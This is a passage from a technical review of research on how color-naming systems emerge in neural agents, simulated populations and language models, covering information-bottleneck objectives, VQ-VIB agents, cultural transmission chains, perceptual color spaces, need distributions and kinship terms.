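Carlsson and colleagues say they don't know exactly why their method works, or which of its features matter. The networks themselves may slightly prefer human-like categories. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of idealized Bayesian learners come to reflect the learners' prior expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites later work by Ferdinand and colleagues that shows the same dynamics in learners that use gradient-based training, as neural networks do.

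If that holds here, the chains reveal a bias in the networks. Yet when Carlsson and colleagues tested a single generation of learning, the networks learned the random systems at least as well as the human ones. Either the bias is too weak to detect in one generation, or it arises only when learning and communication are combined. Measuring how closely the learning-only and communication-only systems resemble human languages would help decide between these explanations.

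The resemblance may also come partly from the data. In every phase, the program draws colors from the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred from human color naming, so the agents practice most on the colors that matter most in the human data. Carlsson and colleagues instead chose the random systems' prototypes with equal probability from the whole chart. This difference, rather than transmission, could explain part of the chains' advantage over the random systems. But it can't easily explain the three-term result, because the theoretical optimum uses the same need distribution and most of the chains produced the human pattern instead of that optimum.

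## Agents trained to limit complexity over a quantized channel

In Carlsson and colleagues' chains, color words stayed simple because each new speaker had to learn them from a small sample. Tucker, Levy and colleagues limited complexity more directly in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022) by adding the trade-off between complexity and accuracy to the training objective, alongside the reward for winning the game. They extended this work in the 2025 paper that contains the steering-wheel example.

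### Why success at one task is not enough

In that example, the passenger's best code for keeping the car straight has one word for the acceptable steering angles and one for all the others. If all angles are equally likely and a tenth of the circle is acceptable, a word carries 0.47 bit of information about the angle on average, compared with 1 bit if the two words split the circle in half.

If only a hundredth of the circle is acceptable, the figure drops to 0.08 bit. The code is still perfect for its task, but it doesn't help a driver who wants to turn left, because the second word covers both left and right.

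### An objective with three weights

Tucker and colleagues therefore train agents to maximize a weighted combination of utility, accuracy and simplicity:

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)]\;-\;\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D[m\,\|\,\hat m]\big]\;-\;\lambda_C\,I(M;W)$$

Here $U(x,y)$ is the utility of the listener's action $y$ when the world is in state $x$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda_I$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction of it, which shrinks as accuracy rises. The subscript $I$ stands for informativeness, which is what Tucker and colleagues call accuracy. The third term is complexity.

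If only $\lambda_C$ is above zero, agents do best by staying silent. If only $\lambda_I$ is, they do best by giving the fullest description the vocabulary allows, and if only $\lambda_U$ is, by using a code like the passenger's word for "straight". Tucker and colleagues expect human-like communication somewhere between these extremes. Their framework adds a task to IB, since setting $\lambda_U$ to zero reduces the objective to the IB objective with $\beta=\lambda_I/\lambda_C$.

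The last two terms are hard to compute exactly for large sets of inputs, so the training program uses bounds instead. For accuracy, the listener includes a decoder, a network that guesses the speaker's color from the word. The penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the color. Tucker, Levy and colleagues show in *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022) that lowering this error lowers an upper bound on the divergence, provided that the speaker's meanings are Gaussian distributions.

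The bound is loose because the decoder uses a single blob where an ideal listener would use a mixture of several. Tucker and colleagues suggest that a single blob may be the more realistic model of a human listener.

### Words as points in a space

The channel is quantized, which means that each word is a learned point in a continuous vector space. Earlier agents mostly used one-hot symbols, which are all equally far apart, so nothing about the symbols themselves could indicate that two words have similar meanings. The new method is called VQ-VIB, for Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck. It handles each color in four steps:

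1. The speaker's network turns the color into the center and spread of a Gaussian cloud in the vector space.
2. The program draws a random point $z$ from that cloud.
3. It replaces $z$ with the nearest vector in a codebook, a list of learned vectors. That vector is the word.
4. The listener's decoder turns the vector back into a color.

The third step, quantization, comes from VQ-VAE, an earlier method that has a codebook but no randomness, so it provides no way to control complexity. The random sampling comes from another method, the variational information bottleneck, which has no discrete words.

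Picking the nearest vector is a discrete step, so backpropagation can't pass through it directly. The program instead adjusts the speaker's weights as if the step had left $z$ unchanged. Two more terms in the objective make this approximation more accurate by pulling the codebook vectors and the speaker's points toward each other.

*Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023) introduced a variant that moves the randomness into the choice of word. The speaker maps each color to a fixed point $z$ and picks codebook vector $\zeta_i$ with probability

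$$q(\zeta_i|m)\propto \exp\left(-\lVert z-\zeta_i\rVert^2\right)$$

If three vectors lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the point, the speaker chooses them 67 percent, 32 percent and just under 2 percent of the time. In both versions, a color near the border between two words sometimes gets one and sometimes the other, as it does among human speakers.

### Putting a price on precision

The complexity penalty works on the clouds. In the Gaussian version, training pushes down the right-hand side of

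$$I(M;W)\;\le\; I(M;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[D[q(z|m)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)]\big]$$

The first inequality holds because the program computes the word from $z$, so the word can't contain more information about the meaning than $z$ does. The last expression measures how far each color's cloud is from a standard Gaussian centered on the origin. It is zero if every cloud equals that Gaussian, in which case the words contain no information about the meaning.

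For example, suppose that in one dimension two equally common meanings have clouds centered at −0.5 and 0.5, and two words are at −1 and 1. Any point below zero becomes the first word, and any point above zero becomes the second.

| Standard deviation of each cloud | Chance of sending the other meaning's word | Actual complexity (bits) | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.84 | 1.50 |
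| 0.5 | 16% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The bound is well above the actual complexity, but they decrease together. A heavier penalty makes the speaker's clouds wider, so they overlap, and colors whose clouds overlap end up sharing words. The codebook stays the same size, but the agents use fewer of its vectors as the penalty grows. Tucker and colleagues consider this a more plausible model of human cognition than fixing a small vocabulary in advance.

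### A penalty for spare words

Many naming systems are equally optimal, because splitting a word into perfect synonyms changes neither complexity nor accuracy. Tucker and colleagues added a small penalty on the entropy of the words to steer agents toward the system with the smallest vocabulary of these, with a weight of 0.05 in the 2022 experiments. Splitting a word that accounts for a quarter of all use into two equally common synonyms raises the entropy by 0.25 bit, so the penalty favors keeping one word.

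The 2025 paper gives a different reason for the term, that it biases agents toward more human-like naming systems at a given complexity. Merging perfect synonyms can't change gNID, which depends only on what the words convey about the colors. The term can therefore build in a resemblance to human naming only if it does more than break ties, perhaps by discouraging rare words. Its small weight suggests a modest effect, but measuring that effect would require a run without the term.

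The penalty's purpose is clearer in the variant with a random choice of word, because the complexity bound compares the speaker's choices with a uniform choice from the whole codebook. On its own, the bound therefore rewards a speaker for choosing at random among synonyms.

### One pair of agents, many color systems

The color game resembles the target-and-distractor game of Chaabouni and colleagues, and the speaker sees a noisy version of the target. The amount of noise and the need distribution come from Zaslavsky and colleagues' model of human color naming. The listener uses its decoder's reconstruction to help choose between the two colors, so the reconstruction contributes to both accuracy and utility.

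Tucker and colleagues set $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_I$ to 1 and trained each pair of agents for 40 epochs, or rounds of training, until it played well. They then raised $\lambda_C$ in equal steps over another 50 epochs. Each pair passed through a series of naming systems, from complex to simple, while the game and the networks stayed the same. Chaabouni and colleagues had needed to change the distractors or the noise to get codes of different complexity.

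The agents' systems lie just below the efficiency frontier and cover the range of complexity in the World Color Survey (WCS). A simple system with five words looks much like Ifugao, a language of the Philippines, and a more complex one looks like Chiquitano, spoken in Bolivia. Tucker and colleagues measured the resemblance across all the languages by finding the agent system nearest to each language and averaging the gNIDs. The table combines the 2025 results with those from 2022, which used a slightly different schedule.

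| Naming systems | Objective | gNID from human languages | Efficiency loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, 2025 | All three terms | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| One-hot, 2025 | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| VQ-VAE, 2025 | Utility only | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| VQ-VIB, 2022 | All three terms | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, 2022 | All three terms | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB, 2022 | Utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| IB-optimal systems | No game | 0.18 | 0 |

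These color words resemble human ones because of the training objective, or the rising penalty that goes with it, not because of the quantized channel. One-hot agents with the full objective matched human languages as well as VQ-VIB agents did, while agents with a quantized channel but no pressure toward accuracy or simplicity matched human languages poorly.

### How much of the resemblance is built in?

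The low efficiency loss is not very surprising, because two of the three terms in the objective are the quantities that define efficiency. But it shows that ordinary neural networks can get very close to the frontier while also playing a game, even though they optimize loose bounds.

The agents' color systems resemble human ones even though the agents never see a human color word. As the complexity penalty rises, the agents move from complex to simple systems along much the same path that Zaslavsky and colleagues used to trace the IB-optimal systems, which already resemble human languages. That may be why the agents end up near human languages and not near one of the many efficient systems that Carlsson and colleagues found to be unlike any human language. The agents also use a need distribution that researchers inferred from human naming.

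The agents trained on utility alone were already efficient. They lose 0.06 to 0.11 bit, less than the 0.18 bit that human languages lose on average. Better efficiency therefore can't explain the contrast with them, and a more likely explanation is that their codes had the wrong complexity. Tucker and colleagues found in 2022 that, without a complexity penalty, VQ-VIB agents settled at an accuracy of around 3.5 bits, whatever the weight on accuracy. Their complexity must have been at least that high, while no WCS language has a complexity above 2.65 bits.

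Such a mismatch in complexity produces a high gNID by itself. Two systems with hard category edges can share no more information than the simpler one contains. The gNID between a 2-bit language and a 3.5-bit code is therefore at least 1 − 2/3.5, or 0.43, even if every boundary in the language is also a boundary in the code. This limit is approximate for the real systems, which have soft edges. It is about equal to the utility-only agents' score of 0.42, so their color boundaries may have been more human-like than the score suggests.

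In 2025, Tucker and colleagues gave the utility-only agents codebooks of different sizes, which should reduce this problem. The comparison is still uneven because each language is matched to the nearest available system. A run that yields one system per epoch provides about 50 candidates at finely spaced levels of complexity, while a handful of fixed codebooks provides far fewer. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the gradual change in complexity was necessary to find a similar system for each language.

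A fairer test would compare codes of equal complexity, with the same number of candidates on each side. It would also measure the distance from each agent system to its nearest language, as Carlsson and colleagues did, because the current score doesn't penalize agents for systems that resemble no language. Because the two studies measure distance differently, their gNIDs aren't directly comparable.

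Tucker and colleagues can reply that they vary the penalty deliberately, because human languages differ in complexity and a theory of color naming should account for the whole range. Their theory does this with a single parameter, whereas an account based on utility has to assume a different environment or vocabulary size for each language. Having many candidate codes also doesn't guarantee close matches, since the codes all lie on one path and the researchers didn't choose where the category boundaries would fall. This is a good argument for the rising penalty as a model of variation across languages, but it doesn't establish how unlike human words the utility-only codes are.

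### Does the game itself make the words more human?

The agents' gNID of 0.151 is slightly better than the 0.18 for IB-optimal systems, which have no task to perform. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues suggested, based on a similar gap, that human-like communication may need both efficiency and utility.

The gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. The optimal systems' figure of 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.10, is the same as the one Zaslavsky and colleagues reported in 2018. They had compared each language with the optimal system at its best-fitting β, which isn't necessarily the optimal system with the lowest gNID. If Tucker and colleagues reused that figure, the agents had an advantage, because each language was compared with its nearest agent system but not necessarily with its nearest optimal one. Using the nearest optimal system could only lower the 0.18. Training the same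 networks with $\lambda_U$ at zero would test more directly whether the game contributes anything.

Some evidence comes from another domain, naming objects in photographs. In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues found that agents' naming systems came closest to English when all three weights were above zero.

A firmer benefit of the accuracy term is that it helps agents learn. Tucker and colleagues trained one-hot agents on the color game by trial and error. Without a reward for accuracy, the agents often failed to develop a useful code, much as in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments. They succeeded consistently when accuracy had a large weight.

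### What the vector space adds

The quantized channel makes the words more useful, though it doesn't make the categories more human. At equal complexity, VQ-VIB agents won more rounds of the color game than one-hot agents. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the vectors, in which words for similar colors lie close together. The word for orange, for example, is near the word for yellow and far from the word for blue. If a speaker sends a neighboring word by chance, the listener still receives a vector close to the right one. In the more complex systems, the vectors form a circle of hues with black and white in the middle.

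Tucker and colleagues measured how well the distance between two words' vectors predicts the CIELAB distance between their colors. The squared correlation was 0.97 for VQ-VIB and 0.76 for one-hot symbols. Different one-hot symbols are all equally far apart, so the 0.76 probably reflects little more than whether two colors share a word. The decoder learns to recover CIELAB positions from the vectors, which makes the close match for VQ-VIB less surprising.

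The same thing happened in a navigation task. A speaker sees a target in a two-dimensional world and sends one message at the start to a listener that can't see the target. The listener then moves, and both agents earn more reward the closer it gets. Tucker and colleagues found that agents learned faster and earned more when training put more weight on accuracy. As the complexity penalty rose, the words covered larger regions, much as a person might switch from coordinates to "north" and "south". Nearby vectors stood for nearby places, and VQ-VIB agents did almost as well as agents that could send any continuous vector.

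The navigation results also suggest that penalizing complexity works better than limiting the vocabulary. In the 2022 version, Tucker and colleagues gave some VQ-VIB agents 100 vectors and others 9. The agents with 100 earned more reward at the same complexity, even below 3.2 bits, the most that nine words can convey.

Neither task tests the conflict in the driving example. In navigation, the reward depends on distance, so more accurate messages are nearly always more useful, and the color game also rewards telling colors apart. Tucker and colleagues came closer with a version of the color game in which the speaker also sees the distractor. The task requires information only about the target, but the accuracy term also rewards describing the distractor. The speaker's words came to depend on both colors, with finer distinctions among oranges and yellows when the distractor was orange, and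 among purples when it was purple. No human naming data exist for this setting, so the experiment can't show whether people would do the same.

### Is an explicit penalty necessary?

Carlsson and colleagues argue that a complexity term in the training objective may not be necessary, since transmission kept their agents' color words simple. They wanted to know whether such words could arise from processes that don't already contain the information bottleneck (IB) principle, and a complexity term builds in part of that principle.

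Their chains also have an advantage with three-term languages, where most of them found the human pattern. Agents that follow the frontier closely would probably name yellow too early, as the IB-optimal systems do. Such an error would hardly affect an average over all the WCS languages, because few of them have only three terms.

The explicit penalty is still useful for building agents. A designer can set the complexity of a code directly, without changing the task or running up to 250 generations, and a complete color run in the 2022 study took about three minutes on a desktop computer. As an account of human language, the method shows what a pressure toward simplicity and accuracy would produce, but it doesn't explain where that pressure would come from in people. Tucker and colleagues ask how speakers could judge the accuracy of their words when they can't see into a listener's mind.

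They propose studying agents that have many tasks at once. A passenger who also had to help the driver park and turn would need words that distinguish angles in general, so rewarding utility alone might come close to rewarding accuracy. If so, utility over many tasks could replace the accuracy term and transmission could replace the complexity term, and agents might develop human-like color words without either term in their objective.

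## What the color space and the need to name colors contribute

Neural agents start with random weights, but much of what researchers give them is based on human data. The agents usually receive colors as coordinates in CIELAB, a color space that models human vision. In several studies they also train most on the colors that people seem to need to name most, judging by naming data. Some of the resemblance between their color words and ours may come from these inputs. The best way to find out is to change the inputs and see whether the words change too.

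### Early simulated populations

This work began before deep learning, with simulated populations of much simpler agents. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, wanted to design robots that could agree on color words. They distinguished three influences on color categories: the body (including the eye), the world (the colors that occur in it), and culture (agreement within a group).

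The agents, typically in populations of ten, saw color chips drawn from a set of 1,269. A program converted the light reflected by each chip to CIELAB. In each round, the speaker looked for a category that fit the target chip and none of the others in view, then sent the word it associated most strongly with that category. The listener pointed to a chip. If it chose the wrong one, it adjusted both its words and its categories, so naming could change how an agent divided up colors.

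Steels and Belpaeme found that this feedback could produce shared categories even when the colors had no pattern for agents to pick up. They also tried colors from real scenes and doubted that patterns in those colors could explain shared categories without communication. But all their models used the same conversion to CIELAB, so the experiments compare the effects of the world and of culture but do not test the effect of the eye.

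### Changing the agents' eyes

Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, varied the agents' color vision. Their model, the category game, reduces color to hue, represented as a number between 0 and 1. The only feature it takes from humans is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change in wavelength that people can detect. The JND is larger in some parts of the spectrum than in others.

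Each round has four steps:

1. Two agents, chosen at random, see two hues that differ by at least the JND. Only the speaker knows which one is the target.
2. If both hues fall into one of the speaker's categories, the speaker splits that category halfway between them and invents a word for each part.
3. The speaker names the target, and the listener guesses which hue the word refers to.
4. After a correct guess, both agents drop their other words for that category. After a wrong one, the listener adds the word to its category for the target.

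At first, categories multiply and agents use many words for similar hues. Then words spread through the population and across neighboring categories, which merge under a single name. After about 10,000 games per agent, a population agrees on at least 90 percent of the spectrum and has roughly 10 to 20 color words.

Baronchelli and colleagues grouped these populations into "worlds" of 50 populations with 50 agents each. Agents in human worlds had the human JND curve. Agents in neutral worlds had the same JND at every hue, equal to the human average. The researchers then measured how widely the color terms in each world were scattered, using the dispersion score that Kay and Regier had developed for the World Color Survey (WCS):

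$$D=\sum_{l,\,l^*}\;\sum_{c\in l}\;\min_{c^*\in l^*}\mathrm{distance}(c,c^*)$$

Here $c$ and $c^*$ are the centers of color terms in two languages, $l$ and $l^*$. Dispersion in the neutral worlds was about 1.14 times that in the human worlds. In the WCS, the randomly rotated languages were also about 1.14 times as dispersed as the real ones.

Because the two kinds of world differ only in the JND, the experiment shows that seeing color differences more finely in some parts of the spectrum than in others can make the color words of isolated populations more alike. The match between the two ratios is weaker evidence, because dispersion measures how close the languages in a world are to one another. Populations that all put their color terms in the same places would also have low dispersion, even if human languages put theirs elsewhere.

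It is also easy to get close to the ratio of 1.14. In a follow-up, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015) call an error below 10 percent small, but a flat JND curve, whose ratio is 1 by definition, misses by only 12 percent. When they tried artificial JND curves, the more irregular ones made populations more alike than real languages are. A bell-shaped curve and an inverted human curve did worse than the human one, but not dramatically. The shape of the curve therefore affects the result, but this test can't single out the human shape.

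The follow-up also shows that human color vision only loosely constrains color words. Of 5,000 populations with the human JND, about 1,300 ended up with 14 categories. Some of these were far from the average 14-category pattern, because the words a population happens to agree on early affect which categories form later. Similarly, most three-term systems in the neural chains of Carlsson and colleagues matched the human pattern, but some did not.

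### The order in which color names appear

In *On the origin of the hierarchy of color names*, Loreto, Mukherjee and Tria (2012) used the category game to study why languages tend to add color words in a similar order. They measured how long populations of 500 or 700 agents took to begin agreeing on names in seven parts of the spectrum. With the human just noticeable difference (JND), agreement came first for reds, then for violet, green/yellow and blue. Orange and cyan came last, in an order that depended on population size. Neither a flat nor an inverted JND reproduced the human order.

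The agents agreed on words first for hues where the eye is least sensitive to changes in wavelength. This is probably because the hues in a round must differ more there, so the agents create fewer categories and have fewer competing words to choose between.

The simulated order only partly matches Berlin and Kay's sequence. Violet appears early although the sequence doesn't include it, and brown is missing. Loreto and colleagues argue that violet light often looks reddish and that brown is a dark orange. Both points are reasonable, but they explain the mismatches after the fact. The model also doesn't represent lightness, so it can't produce the words for dark and light that come first in human languages, and its green/yellow region can't show which of those two colors comes first.

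The two sequences also measure different things. Berlin and Kay described which color words a language has when it has only a few. In the game, populations go on to develop about a dozen words, and the order reflects how quickly they agree on a word for each part of the spectrum. They never stay at three or four words for a while, as many human languages do.

### Scrambling the color space

*Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) offers a stronger test because it uses all three dimensions of color and checks where the categories fall. Gong and colleagues gave simulated agents 2,734 real colors, including duller ones that the WCS chips leave out. For comparison, they rotated each color by a random angle around the lightness axis of CIELAB, which randomized its hue but preserved its lightness and its distance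 from gray. This scattered the yellows around the hue circle, for example, so yellow no longer stuck out from the rest of the space.

The researchers ran 110 populations with each set of colors, to match the number of WCS languages. Agents learned to communicate at a similar pace with either set. With real colors, the typical examples of their categories clustered near the colors that English speakers call red, yellow, green, blue, black and white. With scrambled colors, the typical examples were spread thinly and did not resemble the WCS pattern. In populations of 200 agents, the scrambled colors produced 1.56 times as much dispersion as the real ones. The average distance between the simulated clusters and the WCS clusters was 14.6 with real colors and 21.5 with scrambled ones.

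This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that the shape of color space affects where categories fall. It is also relevant to the role of need. Each color appears only once in the set, so the clusters near human focal colors formed without a need distribution inferred from human naming.

Gong and colleagues go further and call the results decisive evidence that perception is the main cause of universal color categories and culture a secondary one. The experiment doesn't establish that ranking, because it changed the colors and kept the agents' way of communicating the same. To compare the two influences, researchers would have to vary both. Even with real colors, the clusters only approximately matched those in the WCS.

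### Does efficiency depend on human biology?

Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient color naming does not depend on human biology, but their experiment uses CIELAB, a color space modeled on human vision, in three places. The speaker receives colors as CIELAB coordinates, CIELAB distances determine which distractors are allowed, and the researchers compute accuracy from meanings defined in CIELAB.

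Efficiency is therefore relative to a human color space. Bees see ultraviolet light, so agents trained on a model of bee vision might develop words that are just as efficient by that model but group flowers in ways that look arbitrary to people. Such a result would support the claim that efficiency is general and show that human-like categories depend on human vision.

Using CIELAB doesn't guarantee human-like words. Kågebäck and colleagues' agents used the same space and developed different categories. The 302 efficient systems that Carlsson and colleagues generated at random also used it and had different categories. The color space makes some boundaries more likely than others, but the task and transmission may also matter. None of these neural experiments repeated training with a scrambled space, although researchers have tried different color coordinates with language models.

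### Color categories from photographs

A study can start from something other than CIELAB. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for color categories in a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of objects. Nobody had trained it to name colors or to communicate.

The researchers replaced the trained network's final layer and kept the rest fixed. They trained the new layer to sort images of colored words into between four and nine classes, each based on a narrow band of hues, then tested it on all the hues in between. When they moved the training bands, many boundaries between classes stayed in roughly the same places, which suggested about seven categories around the hue circle. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the boundaries should have moved with the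 bands.

These categories were not perfectly sharp. The researchers measured how far the boundaries moved as the training bands shifted, and compared these movements with two simulations. The distribution of boundary movements overlapped by 74 percent with the distribution for a network trained directly on color categories, and by 48 percent with the one for a system without fixed boundaries. Ten people then did a similar matching task, and their category boundaries largely agreed with the network's.

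To find out whether the categories came from the photographs or from the task, de Vries and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network did not develop human-like color categories, so the colors in the photographs were not enough to produce them, and the task mattered. But recognizing 1,000 kinds of objects also requires far more detail than telling two kinds of scenes apart, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning about objects from the effect of having a harder task.

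People also shaped this network's inputs. They took the photographs and chose which objects to label, and the cameras and screens they used record and reproduce color for human eyes. The study still shows that color categories can form without communication. This fits evidence that infants categorize some colors before they can talk, and that a patient who had trouble naming colors could still categorize them.

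*Name Your Colour For the Task* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2022) also bases color categories on recognition, but less independently of human perception. Its system, CQFormer, repaints a photograph in a small palette and passes it to a second network that identifies what the image shows. Training rewards correct identification, grouping similar colors together, and keeping the palette varied.

That second reward builds in much of what makes a color category look human. Su and colleagues added it because an earlier system, trained only to preserve recognition, often assigned nearby colors to different palette entries. If a system can repaint the image in any way that helps recognition, success at recognition doesn't necessarily produce sensible color categories.

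Su and colleagues also started CQFormer from the three-color system that speakers of Nafaanra used in 1978, with words for light, dark and warm or reddish colors. When they allowed a fourth color, CQFormer added a yellow-green. They see this as a match with Berlin and Kay's sequence, in which yellow or green comes next. The result is weak evidence that a recognition task alone produces the human order, because the first three categories came from a human language and a yellow-green would fit the prediction whether yellow or green came next.

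### How need can move a boundary

Perception determines which colors are easy to confuse, and the need to name each color determines how much those confusions matter. A change in need can therefore move the best place for a boundary between color words, even if the color space stays the same.

In the ring of four chips, for example, splitting the chips into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is as good as splitting them into {2, 3} and {4, 1} when speakers need all four equally often. Now suppose speakers need chips 1 and 2 each 35 percent of the time, and chips 3 and 4 each 15 percent.

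| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Objective at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.88 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| {2, 3} and {4, 1} | 1 | 0.28 | **−0.13** |

Lower values are better, so at this β the better split gives the two common chips different words. An agent trained with these needs might therefore draw different boundaries from one trained with equal needs, even if both saw colors the same way.

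### Do people name the colors they need most?

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, looked for evidence of need in how precisely languages name different colors. For each chip $c$, they calculated the listener's average surprisal at learning the target, which Kågebäck and colleagues also measured for their agents:

$$S(c)=\sum_w P(w|c)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(c|w)}$$

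When a chip has low surprisal, the words people use for it narrow down well which chip they mean. In all 110 WCS languages, warm colors such as reds and yellows had lower surprisal than blues and greens.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this to what people talk about. They analyzed photographs (20,000, according to MIT News) in which people had marked the main objects, and found that objects tend to be warm-colored and backgrounds cool-colored. If people mostly need color words to pick out objects, they should develop more precise words for warm colors.

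To test whether the overall usefulness of color also matters, researchers collected new data from speakers of English and Bolivian Spanish and from the Tsimane', who live by farming, hunting and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon. Participants named 80 color chips and gave the usual colors of familiar things such as blood, grass and bananas.

| Measure | Tsimane' | Bolivian Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
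| Terms that were the most common name for some chip | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Average surprisal (bits) | 4.88 | 3.86 | 3.80 |
| Equally likely chips that would give the same surprisal | 29 | 15 | 14 |
| Uncertainty about color words for familiar things (bits) | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The Tsimane' divide colors in much the same way as the other groups, but speakers agree less about which word to use. They were also less likely to mention color when describing familiar objects, and they used color words more for artificially colored objects than for natural ones. Gibson and colleagues suggest that industrialization makes color words more useful because it produces objects that differ only in color.

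The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The Tsimane' differ from Boston students in much more than the number of manufactured objects around them. Perception could also explain the advantage of warm colors. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colors and emotions, notes that people can distinguish smaller physical differences among warm colors than among cool ones. If warm colors look more varied, languages might have more words for them even if speakers need to name all colors equally often.

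In 2019, Zaslavsky and colleagues similarly showed that the structure of perceptual space could account for the greater precision of warm color words. They also found signs in the naming data that need has an effect beyond what perception predicts, so they agreed with Gibson and colleagues that need matters, but for a different reason. MIT News reports that Gibson hopes to study languages spoken in snowy or desert regions, where backgrounds have different colors. Such a comparison would help separate the two explanations, because the speakers' surroundings would differ much more than their color vision.

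### Estimating need without circularity

Estimates of how often people need to name each color differ depending on whether they come from photographs or naming data. Photographs are independent of the color words that researchers want to explain, but what stands out in a photograph may not be what people talk about. Human languages resemble optimal systems much more closely when need is inferred from naming data, but this is partly because the estimate comes from the same data it is used to explain.

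In 2021 Twomey and colleagues inferred a separate need distribution for each of 130 languages. They found that some regions of color space were in 30 times as much demand as others. The colors in greatest demand tended to be those of salient objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat. Fruit colors don't depend on color words, so this correlation suggests that the inferred distributions capture something about the world as well as the naming data. The correlation doesn't show how much of the fit to human languages comes from real need and how much from fitting the distributions to those languages' color words.

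Simulations could help because researchers can set need directly, but most existing checks test other properties of the categories, not their resemblance to human ones. Baronchelli and colleagues' dispersion result held when they changed how often different hues appeared. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks stayed efficient when need followed the colors of salient objects instead of being equal across colors. Neither result settles whether need makes the categories more human-like.

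Carlsson and colleagues could run the missing experiment by repeating their chains with equal need for all colors, then with need based on photographs, and measuring the gNID to the nearest human language each time. If the chains stayed as close to human languages as before, transmission and the color space would explain more of the resemblance. If the distance grew sharply, much of the earlier resemblance would have come from the inferred need distribution.

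### Kinship terms, where nothing looks alike

Kinship, unlike color, has no equivalent of the CIELAB space. A speaker might confuse two similar greens but will rarely confuse a mother with a grandfather. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2026) therefore adapted the information bottleneck (IB) framework so that each of the speaker's meanings is exactly one relative, with no uncertainty about which.

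They measure information loss, $L$, by how little probability the listener gives to the right relative. It splits into three parts:

$$L=H(U)-C+\mathbb{E}_w\big[D[\tilde q_s(u|w)\,\|\,q_l(u|w)]\big]$$

$H(U)$ is the uncertainty about the relative before the listener hears a word, and $C$ is the complexity of the naming system. The last term measures how far the listener's interpretation, $q_l$, is from that of an ideal listener, $\tilde q_s$. With an ideal listener, this term is zero, so $L = H(U)-C$ and every naming system lies on the optimal curve, whatever its categories.

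For example, a language could use one word for a mother's elder brother and a daughter's daughter. If people used that word as often as an ordinary one, the two words would be equally efficient by this measure. On the ring of colors, removing the blur would likewise make opposite pairs as accurate as adjacent ones, with 1 bit each. Efficiency favors sensible color categories only because the speaker's meanings for similar colors overlap. Without some such structure, efficiency doesn't favor any way of grouping things over another.

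In 2012, Kemp and Regier introduced structure into kinship differently, by measuring complexity as the number of logical rules needed to define a language's terms. A word for grandmothers has a short definition in terms of parents and sex, while a word for the odd pair above would need a longer one, so their measure favors some groupings over others.

Le and colleagues trained neural agents on a family tree with 32 relatives besides the speaker. One agent named a relative with a single word, and the other had to pick that relative from six candidates. The agents' codes grew more complex with training, so the researchers stopped each run when its accuracy was closest to that of a human language, treating this as a stand-in for people's limited lifespans.

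The resulting systems were close to the optimal curve, closer than human kinship systems paired with simulated listeners whose interpretations were wrong 1 percent of the time. Distance from the curve depends only on the listener, so this shows that the listening agent had learned its partner's words well, not that the agents grouped relatives as any human language does. Part of the similarity in complexity also comes from the choice of stopping point, which selects systems about as accurate as human ones.

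Le and colleagues treat need more realistically than most color experiments do. They estimate it separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. But these counts still depend partly on each language's words. English speakers usually say "my brother" whether he is older or younger, so the researchers split those counts evenly. The English estimate therefore can't show which brother people mention more, while the Vietnamese estimate can because Vietnamese has separate words for the two.

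The agents also did not learn from these need estimates. Training presented all relatives equally often, and the researchers used the human distributions only to choose a stopping point and score the results. A direct test would train agents with each language's need distribution and compare both their kinship categories and their efficiency with those of the language's speakers.

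## Large language models as color namers and learners

Unlike the small neural agents, which started with random weights and no language, large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human text, much of which mentions color. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had models name the World Color Survey (WCS) chips in English. In a second experiment, models learned made-up color words and passed them on, as people did in the chains of Xu and colleagues. The results of both experiments depend on what the models had already learned about color, which earlier studies had begun to measure.

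### Color knowledge from text alone

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested three models trained only on text. For pairs of 18 common English color terms, they compared the similarity of a model's internal vectors for the two words with the similarity of the two colors in CIELAB. The match was modest. The rank correlation reached 0.26 for BERT, a widely used model from 2018, but no correlation was significant when the researchers shuffled the colors. Simple counts of which words appear near each other reached 0.17. The way people write about colors therefore carries some information about how the colors look.

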